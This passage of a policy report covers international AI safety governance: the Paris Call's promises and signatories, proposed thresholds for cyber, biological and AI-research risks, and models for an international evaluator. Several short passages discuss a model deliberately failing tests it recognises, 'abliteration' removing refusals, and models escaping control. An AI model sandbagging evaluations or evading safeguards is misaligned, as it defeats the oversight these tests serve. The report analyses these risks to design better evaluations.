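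France is not on that list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also reported that it had not signed. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, which doesn't make every EU member a signatory. Other leaders can still sign the call.

### What the Paris Call promises

France hosted the meeting for the next declaration, the Paris Call. On November 9, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Unlike the September declaration, the Paris Call has companies among its signatories, and it consists mostly of promises rather than requests.

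The table sets out the main promises, based on the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Who promises | Promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Who will write it, and by when |
| All signatories | Publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and create a public repository | What counts as sensitive |
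| All signatories | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | What applies where no authority has done either |
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | How much detail to give |
| Developers | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Developers | Be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | When they must do so |
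| Governments | Offer safe and confidential channels for whistleblowers | How these would work across borders |

The common framework is to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act with growing autonomy or escape control. Most developers already use a similar list. The signatories expect the framework to be based on common technical standards and test methods, and they see a role for the International Network in making results easier to compare.

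The promise to publish results in a standard format may prove the most useful one, because companies may count successes differently. Suppose one company reports that its model succeeded in a simulated attack 60% of the time, counting a success if any of ten attempts worked, while another allows one attempt and reports 20%. If attempts are independent, the first model succeeds in only about 9% of single attempts, so the second is more than twice as likely to succeed on each attempt. Without a standard format, readers might not see how many attempts each company allowed, and would think the first model was much more dangerous.

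How much the repository helps will depend on what companies put in it. The text lists test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results only as things it "could" include. Companies can also withhold sensitive findings. Some of these would help attackers, but if the repository allowed redactions as broad as those in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, it might omit what other governments most need to know.

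The strength of the promise to comply with national standards depends on what each country's authorities have done. In the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would create a federal regulator for frontier models. An authority could also "recognise" a company's existing framework, in which case the company would be promising to follow its own rules. The clause could have considerable force if several governments recognised the same demanding standard, but that would require agreements the signatories have yet to make.

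The clause on independent evaluation adds even less. Developers will support outside testing where appropriate and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI's limited pilot with Transluce already meets that description.

The closest thing to an agreed consequence is the promise of shutdown. This promise is valuable because it covers training and internal use, where this year's worst incidents began. It doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, because the developer no longer controls them. The developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing requests, and agree that it is important to address this without losing the benefits of open models.

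The Paris Call specifies no result that would require a shutdown, so a developer can keep the shutdown promise by building a switch and never using it. The companies' promise in Seoul was stronger in this respect because it tied a halt to a threshold, though each company chose its own.

Signatories also promise to share information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and to develop early warning systems. They recognise the value of a shared way of classifying incidents, which would help evaluators learn which dangers their tests had missed. But they agree only to explore whether a mechanism for international cooperation would help. Governments also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

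### Who signed, and who objected

Government pages give different numbers of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn. Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation.

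The Dutch government's list, published on November 10, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. It includes only nine companies because it omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without explanation.

The wording also varies slightly. In an introductory passage, the Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas where participants want immediate results. The same sentence in the Canadian version does not mention it. Verification means checking whether others have kept their promises, and none of the detailed commitments explains how to do that.

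Some of the ten companies have little to do with the risks at issue. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Only two of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, are on the Paris list.

Members of the International Network are also divided over the two declarations. The table uses the September 21 list for the Call for Control and the longer November 10 list for the Paris Call.

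| Network member | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Commission president | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Canada is the only country that belongs to the network in its own right and signed both declarations. Fifteen of the 20 countries that signed in September, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, are missing from the November list. Some may simply not have got round to signing, and the Paris text does not contradict the September one. But the network's testers now have to build a common framework for governments that have endorsed different documents or none.

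*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, complained that it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The criticism is fair. A developer that signed the declaration could find that its model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon and release it anyway. If the developer disclosed the risk and no national authority had a standard against the release, it could argue that it had kept every promise. Companies might have refused to sign anything stricter, and Macron may have preferred a weak text that Anthropic and OpenAI would sign to a strong one without them. Even so, the declaration is only useful if the common framework follows, and the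 signatories set no deadline for it.

### The UN, the G7 and the G20

The larger international bodies have contributed less on evaluation. In May 2026, G7 ministers updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process. Under this voluntary scheme, companies describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI, which helps outsiders compare companies' practices but doesn't test their models. The nine declarations that G7 leaders adopted in Évian in June don't mention the scheme, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* points out.

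At the same summit, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI. Sam Altman told the leaders that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up rules and that safety shouldn't be left to technology companies, SecurityWeek reported. A US government order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, issued days earlier, overshadowed the discussion.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. The General Assembly created it to discuss cooperation, not to negotiate binding rules. A scientific panel created alongside it is supposed to inform governments without prescribing policy. The panel could therefore assess evidence about dangerous capabilities, but telling governments which ones to forbid would exceed its role.

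The heads of three of the largest AI companies warned the UN Security Council on September 23 that increasingly powerful systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to *Pour le bien de l'humanité*, an article on the French website Developpez. Dario Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. The Council can bind UN members, but a briefing from executives doesn't commit any government to testing a model.

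The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that the UK wants to bring international AI standards to the group. The UK has the most experienced government testers in Europe and coordinated the network's guide. It could therefore give the G20 ready-made advice on running automated tests, but it has no agreed threshold to propose.

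## Can common thresholds be written?

Governments promised shared thresholds in Seoul but have not yet written them. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues, who proposed the common floor, tried to turn the wording of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into numbers an outsider could check. They produced a test for cyberattacks, a formula for automated AI research and, for biological weapons, a list of missing evidence. One of them works at CeSIA, the French centre that said the Paris Call was too weak, so they probably want thresholds to succeed, but they are open about how many of their figures are guesses.

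### Expected harm, worked through for one kind of attack

For misuse, the researchers use the same expected-harm formula that a threshold like Google's calls for. They multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the average damage, once with the AI model and once without it. They do this for each kind of attack and add up the results. They also multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model, since a model anyone can download reaches more criminals than one only staff can use.

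Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Reported losses are far smaller, at $16.6 billion across the 859,532 complaints the FBI received in 2024, but many victims never report the crime. The researchers divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals take over a network and demand payment.

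| Ransomware against large companies | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 50,000 | Assumption |
| Share that succeed | 50% | Assumption |
| Damage per success | $4 million | Assumption |
| Harm without AI | $100 billion | Product of the three, chosen so that all ten kinds add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of the model | 5,000 (10% more) | Assumption |
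| Share of extra attempts that succeed | 60% | Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones |
| Added harm if anyone can use the model online | $12 billion | 5,000 × 60% × $4 million |

Only the 60% comes from testing a model, and that was on a simulated network that nobody was defending. The researchers also estimated the same chance by multiplying experts' figures for each phase of a ransomware attack, and got 8.4%. With that figure, the added harm would be $1.7 billion instead of $12 billion. The researchers call the sevenfold gap an open question.

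The calculation also counts only the 5,000 extra attempts, although the criminals behind the other 50,000 could use the model too. If their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the harm would grow by another $20 billion, more than the whole amount in the table.

The method of release then changes the result enormously.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier (assumed) | Added harm from this kind of attack |
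|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 2 | $24 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | 1 | $12 billion |
| Anyone online, with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Approved users only | 0.009 | $108 million |
| The developer's staff only | About 0 | About 0 |

No measurements support these multipliers. To replace them with measured values, auditors would need to know how often a developer approves a criminal by mistake, how often users bypass the safeguards, and how well the developer protects the model from theft. The researchers set the multiplier for approved users at 0.001 for unskilled criminals and 0.09 for governments, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers.

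Across all ten kinds of attack, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in damage a year. The researchers compare this with the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, although that figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total. Public access would add more than $1 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion. Access for approved users would add $0.32 billion, but whether it stays below $1 billion depends on the assumed multipliers. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public.

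A bigger difficulty with using the total as a threshold is that about $49.7 billion of it comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes that need little skill. By the researchers' calculation, a model that never completed The Last Ones would still add about $49.9 billion, so the total hardly separates a weak model from a strong one. The researchers also assume that AI doesn't help defenders, who probably have the most to gain against these low-skill crimes. If AI cancelled all the added harm from those crimes, $18.25 billion would remain, so the conclusion about public access would still hold. But a government couldn't reliably use the dollar figure to decide which of two models needs stronger safeguards.

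### A floor based on one completed attack

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed cyber floor on whether a model can complete The Last Ones at all, not on the dollar figure. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could do this with up to 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools, which no model had done before 2026. The researchers chose a threshold of zero because someone would have to defend any other number, such as a 5% success rate.

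Under the floor, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had the same duty for two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI had classified it as High under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, and its caution was voluntary.

One detail of the rule doesn't work as intended. The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky attempt can't decide the matter. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25%. Negotiators who wanted real protection against luck could require a lower end above 5%, but that would take 3 successes in 10, and GPT-5.5 would have stayed below the floor. The simpler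 rule, which accepts a single success, is probably better because a model is very unlikely to get through a 32-step attack by luck, even though it can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

The number of attempts matters more. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. The researchers want evaluators to fix the number in advance, and an agreement would have to specify it.

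The floor has also become outdated quickly. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the AI Security Institute's harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. If most new frontier models can cross the floor, it still imposes a useful duty on all of them, but it no longer shows which ones need the most care. Anterola and colleagues expected this and proposed two higher levels, one for finding unknown software flaws without human help and one for breaking into well-defended networks from start to finish. For the first, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, on which the best score was about 20%. They don't name a test for the second, but Zero Energy might work if the institute added active defenders.

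### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, the same formula would count casualties instead of dollars, but the researchers could not fill it in. Police, insurers and companies record cyberattacks every day, so someone can correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many people they would harm. Experts can estimate these numbers, but there are too few attacks to check the estimates against.

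The researchers develop only one part, the chance of success. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. AI has helped most with planning, which depends on information, and less with stages that depend on materials and laboratory skill. Those later stages hold most attackers back, though automated laboratories may make them easier.

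How reassuring this is depends on whether the threshold measures the relative or absolute increase in risk. If an attacker has a 40% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of then completing the remaining steps, the overall chance of success is 0.4%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% doubles the overall chance to 0.8%, an increase of only 0.4 percentage points.

Anterola and colleagues sketch a future floor based on the ratio. A model would cross it if simulations based on experts' estimates gave at least a 10% chance that the model doubled an attacker's chance of success. They would count only help with the later stages, so a model couldn't cross the floor just by improving plans. This makes sense if most attackers can already plan well without AI. If they can't, the restriction is too lenient, because doubling the chance of a good plan adds as much risk in the formula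 as doubling the chance of success in the laboratory.

The available tests don't provide the numbers needed for common thresholds. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the best models scored about 52% and human experts about 22%, but the test covers only part of the process. On questions about planning, models had nearly reached the maximum score. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest to covering the whole process. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. A later model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so all of these differences could be noise.

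The researchers wanted a test that models hadn't yet mastered, that several organisations had validated and that covered an attack from beginning to end, but they found none. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, is working on better methods for the EU.

The problem extends beyond biology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Methods from nuclear power assume that engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

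Governments could instead agree on the wording of a threshold, since all three companies' lower biological thresholds describe significant help for people with limited expertise. But they could still disagree about whether a model had reached it. Anthropic wrote in April that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the company's own lower threshold. For now, it would be more useful for countries to agree to pay for a common trial with enough participants to distinguish a result of 1.8 from one of 2.

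### Testing whether a model breaks the trend

Automated AI research has no attackers to count, so Anterola and colleagues measure how fast AI is improving. Under their floor, a company would have to act when a model caused progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy.

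The figure of five comes from OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic's threshold is double speed for a year, which brings (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the speed bring the same amount, (5 − 1) × 3 = 12.

The two thresholds still aren't interchangeable. A company that tripled its speed for a year would make 24 extra months of progress, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires, without reaching the floor. The floor is lenient because the researchers wanted a threshold all three companies had already implicitly accepted. Anthropic stated in November that it had met its own threshold, but that doesn't mean it had reached the floor.

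To apply the floor, an evaluator divides the points a company's best model has gained on the index by the time since an earlier model, and compares this rate with a baseline. The researchers tried this on Mythos Preview, using scores they read off an Anthropic chart.

| Comparison | Points gained | Days between releases | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
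| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Mythos Preview was below the limit of five in both comparisons. The researchers use Opus 4.5 for their main result because Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before Mythos Preview, and over a short gap one unusually good model can look like a change in the trend.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The baseline in the table starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls in the faster period. If Anthropic's models improved at the slower rate before then, a baseline from that earlier period would be about 8.6 points a year (16.4 ÷ 1.9), and Mythos Preview's ratio would be about 5.1, just over the limit. This calculation is rough because Epoch's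 finding covers the whole industry and Anthropic uses its own selection of benchmarks. But the researchers leave open whether the baseline should cover 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and that choice could determine whether a company has to act.

A company could also affect the result by timing its releases. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 134 days later, the measured rate would have halved. An auditor could prevent this by recording when each model finished training. Outsiders need that information anyway, because companies use some models internally for months. The data Anthropic published on its models in December included three unreleased ones, and the one from November scored well above the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

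The test can't show whether progress sped up because a company automated its research or because it bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues answer that faster progress deserves attention whatever the cause, since it also brings other dangers closer. That is a good reason for a safety rule, but it departs from the companies' thresholds, which are about automation. The test also measures progress that engineers made before the new model could help them. By the time a company's progress reached five times the trend, its next models might already be improving even faster.

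### Computing power

Legislators have mostly used a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, from how many chips it will use and for how long. Nobody has to agree on a test, and the model can't influence the result. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the European threshold.

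According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A law that relied only on California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations might therefore miss some of the most capable models. Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would also catch many older, weaker models that took just as much computing power.

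### Perplexity

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure that does reflect better training methods. His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

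Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. In OpenAI's published figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they understand and can monitor their models better. He didn't propose a figure for the first limit. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called on November 30 for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

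Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

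It can also show a change in pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast. If the proposed floor's limit of five applied to loss, OpenAI would have crossed it. Nobody has proposed applying it to loss, and loss falling five times as fast may not mean that ability is improving five times as fast, so negotiators would need to set a separate limit for each measure.

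Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI used material from its own codebase, which its competitors can't see. If OpenAI shared it, competitors could train on it and lower their loss without improving their models, so an independent body would have to keep the text secret and run the measurement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on December 4 but described three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

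Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. A developer could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. Developers would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

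The first objection rules out using loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements. The second is harder to answer, because a limit that companies can easily avoid would mostly restrain the honest ones. Kaplan would also track a model's general ability once its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but measuring them means going back to tests.

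Each trigger becomes available at a different time, which suggests using more than one.

| Trigger | When a developer can know the result | How a dangerous model could stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Efficient training methods |
| Perplexity | After pretraining | Extensive reinforcement learning, or training that worsens the score |
| Completed cyber range | After training | Deliberate failure, or a danger other than cyberattacks |
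| Rate of progress | After several months of models | Steady progress at four times the trend |

Governments could use computing power and perplexity to decide which models need expensive tests, and apply the thresholds that trigger safeguards only to the test results. A model wrongly flagged at the first stage would then usually face unnecessary testing rather than a blocked release. Missing a model that needs testing would be more serious, so the first-stage thresholds should be low.

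### Problems that any common test inherits

A model may do worse on purpose when it recognises a test. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's weaker result in Anthropic's biology trial. Deliberate failure can undermine even a floor based on a single success. For example, a model might complete a cyber range in 60% of attempts when it tries, but recognise 90% of attempts as tests and fail those deliberately. It would then succeed in only 6% of attempts and have a 54% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. If it never recognised the test, that chance would be about 0.01%.

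Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but no one yet knows how to prove that a model has performed as well as it can. An agreement could at least treat a result as inconclusive when there are signs that the model detected it was being tested. The developer would then have to repeat the test or apply the safeguards, and couldn't count the model's failure at the task as a pass.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI describes a typical example, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Near the maximum, even a much better model scores only slightly higher. Anterola and colleagues rejected one popular set of cyber tasks for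 their floor because models already scored about 93% on it.

Replacing a test changes what a threshold means unless evaluators work out how scores on the old and new tests correspond. They can do this by giving both tests to the same models. If models that score 60% on the old test tend to score 20% on the new one, a threshold of 60% becomes 20%. This works only if evaluators introduce the new test while the old one is still useful, so an agreement should require them to start using both early.

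A test can become useless sooner if its questions leak into training data. Evaluators can check for this by comparing a model's score on the old questions with its score on new ones of the same difficulty. A model that gets 80% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones has probably seen some of the answers. Questions from a shared international test are especially likely to leak, because more people handle them and every developer wants to pass.

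Keeping questions secret protects the test but makes it harder for other people to find its mistakes. In biology, secrecy is hard to avoid, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with a weapon may itself help someone make one. OpenAI hasn't published the method for some of its biological tests, and outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's trials with experts. Governments could publish the threshold, the number of participants and the margin of error while showing the tasks only to testers with security clearance. A country without such testers would still have to accept the result of a test that none of its own experts had seen.

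## What form could an international evaluator take?

Somebody would have to keep those tasks secret, run them on each new model and report the results to governments. The main proposals fall into five designs. National institutes could agree on methods and accept each other's results. The standards bodies ISO and IEC could publish a technical standard. An international body could certify countries' regulators, as happens in civil aviation, or send its own inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. The most modest design is a scientific panel that reports on AI but does not test models.

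Where nobody has built the design yet, the entries in the table are estimates based on similar bodies.

| Design | Who writes the criteria | Who runs the tests | Access needed | Time to revise a test | If a developer or state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | The institutes write methods; each country sets its threshold | The developer's home institute | The unreleased model | Months to two years | Home law applies; other countries can keep the model out |
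| ISO and IEC standard | National delegations, led by industry | Developers or hired certifiers | Whatever the developer shows the certifier | Usually five years | Nothing, unless a law or customer requires the standard |
| Certified regimes | Member governments | National regulators | The regulators' staff and files | Weeks for a regulator's own test | The country loses its certificate |
| Inspectorate | Agency staff, with governments' approval | National regulators, later also inspectors | Training plans, data centres and unreleased models | Weeks to years, depending on who must approve | A report to governments, and perhaps a loss of AI chips |
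| Scientific panel | Nobody | Nobody | Published research | Does not apply | Nothing |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, first circulated in July 2023 by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, describes four possible institutions, two of them directly relevant to evaluation. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The other two would spread access to AI and do safety research. The paper describes early work on standards at ISO and IEC, but little help with applying them and little oversight. The International Network's guide now offers some of that help, but no international body checks whether anyone follows it.

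### National institutes that accept each other's results

In the network design, the institutes write the test procedures together and each one tests the developers in its own country. The International Network has started work on the procedures, but its members have not promised to rely on each other's results.

Under a 1981 OECD decision, a member country must accept another member's safety data on a pesticide or industrial chemical if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and the OECD's rules of good laboratory practice. Each government still decides whether companies may sell the chemical. The system now includes non-members such as India, Brazil and South Africa, probably because it spares companies repeated animal tests and leaves the final decision to each government.

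The rules on laboratory practice grew out of American officials' discovery in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest commercial testing laboratories, had falsified animal studies that regulators had relied on. Laboratories must now keep their raw data and open their records to government inspectors, and experts from other countries check how well those inspectors work.

Checking another country's inspectors can take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator did not accept the inspectorates of all EU countries until 2019. AI institutes could go faster by sharing the work. The network's ten members would need 90 assessments if each assessed the other nine, but only ten if a joint team assessed each member and the rest accepted its report.

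Unlike a pesticide, an AI model may change every few weeks, so recognition would have to apply to a particular version. Testers can identify a version by its hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. But if a developer issued 20 versions a year, no institute could run a laboratory trial with novices on each. A workable rule might require quick tests of every version, and a new trial only when scores on the quick tests rose by more than an agreed amount.

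Under this design, governments would also have to trust an institute whose own government may want the model released. Putting a foreign tester on each team would help, but the United States could not easily agree to this for cyberattack tests because its benchmarks are classified.

If a developer refuses to hand over a model, the network can do nothing, though the developer's home government might be able to compel it. Other jurisdictions with market-access laws, such as the EU, could keep out any model that lacks a recognised result.

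### A board for AI like the one for finance

A network of technical institutes has nobody to settle political disagreements, such as how much risk a threshold should allow. The international forum that Sam Altman proposed to G7 leaders in June could settle them. PYMNTS reported that he wanted the forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse models' abilities and risks impartially, and help countries cooperate.

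An OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) said that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) attributes the same account to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, so both reports depend on the company that proposed the forum.

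The G20 created the Financial Stability Board after the financial crisis of 2008. The board coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters and promotes the policies they agree on (FSB, 2026). Its national members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It doesn't supervise banks, and its decisions aren't legally binding. Members review each other's progress and publish the results, which embarrasses those that are slow to act. An AI version could ask the institutes for test methods, decide which thresholds to recommend and publish a list of the countries that have put them into law.

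Finance also shows that governments may not carry out consequences they agreed in advance. After 2008, the authorities spent years planning how to wind up a large international bank without a government rescue. Switzerland had such a plan ready when Credit Suisse was about to fail in March 2023, but instead used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS, with state support. A government that had promised to block a dangerous model could likewise choose to do something else when the time came.

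Carney has said little about how an AI board would work. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November, he suggested that countries start by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) found no indication of who would organise this or how countries would take part. At the G7, Amodei and Hassabis called for a narrower group, a US-led coalition that would shape the rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

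### A technical standard from ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI in which every national delegation has an equal vote, so Egypt and Brazil count as much as the United States. This gives the committee a better claim to represent the world than a network of ten members. However, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* explains that industry leads most standards work and that the committee can only respond to proposals from its members. The committee therefore won't produce a standard for biology trials unless a delegation proposes one.

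The two organisations neither test products nor penalise anyone. A developer can ignore their standards unless a law refers to them or a customer insists on them. A standard can become binding very quickly, without a treaty, once a law refers to it.

A certificate might leave out what a company's models can do. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing risks. The certificate doesn't show whether the company's latest model can help a novice grow a pathogen. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, and its policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks when the company built Mythos Preview.

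Access is a smaller problem. ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards, and most are behind a paywall. The price is trivial for OpenAI but might matter to a new testing institute with a small budget, and citizens who want to know what a certificate means would have to pay to read the standard.

Standards are slow to revise, so they suit things that change slowly, such as definitions, the format of a test report or the rules for calculating a margin of error. They suit the tests themselves much less well, because tests can become outdated within months. In 2026, the AI Security Institute's first company-network range went from unsolved to superseded by a harder one within eight months.

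### Certifying countries, as in aviation

Civil aviation has had something like a shared minimum standard since 1944. The Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), obliges member countries to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crew, provided the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Countries may set stricter rules for their own airlines. A country that doesn't follow a standard has to tell ICAO how its rules differ.

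For decades nobody checked systematically whether countries enforced the rules they had adopted. ICAO began mandatory safety audits of all its members only in 1999, 55 years after the convention. The auditors examine the national regulator rather than testing aircraft. They check whether the regulator has enough legal power, employs enough qualified inspectors and makes airlines fix the problems it finds.

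ICAO can't ground an airline either, so it depends on other countries to act on its findings. In 2015, after an audit, it published a serious warning about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the American regulator lowered Thailand's safety rating that December. Thai airlines needed to land in other countries, so Thailand rechecked them, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

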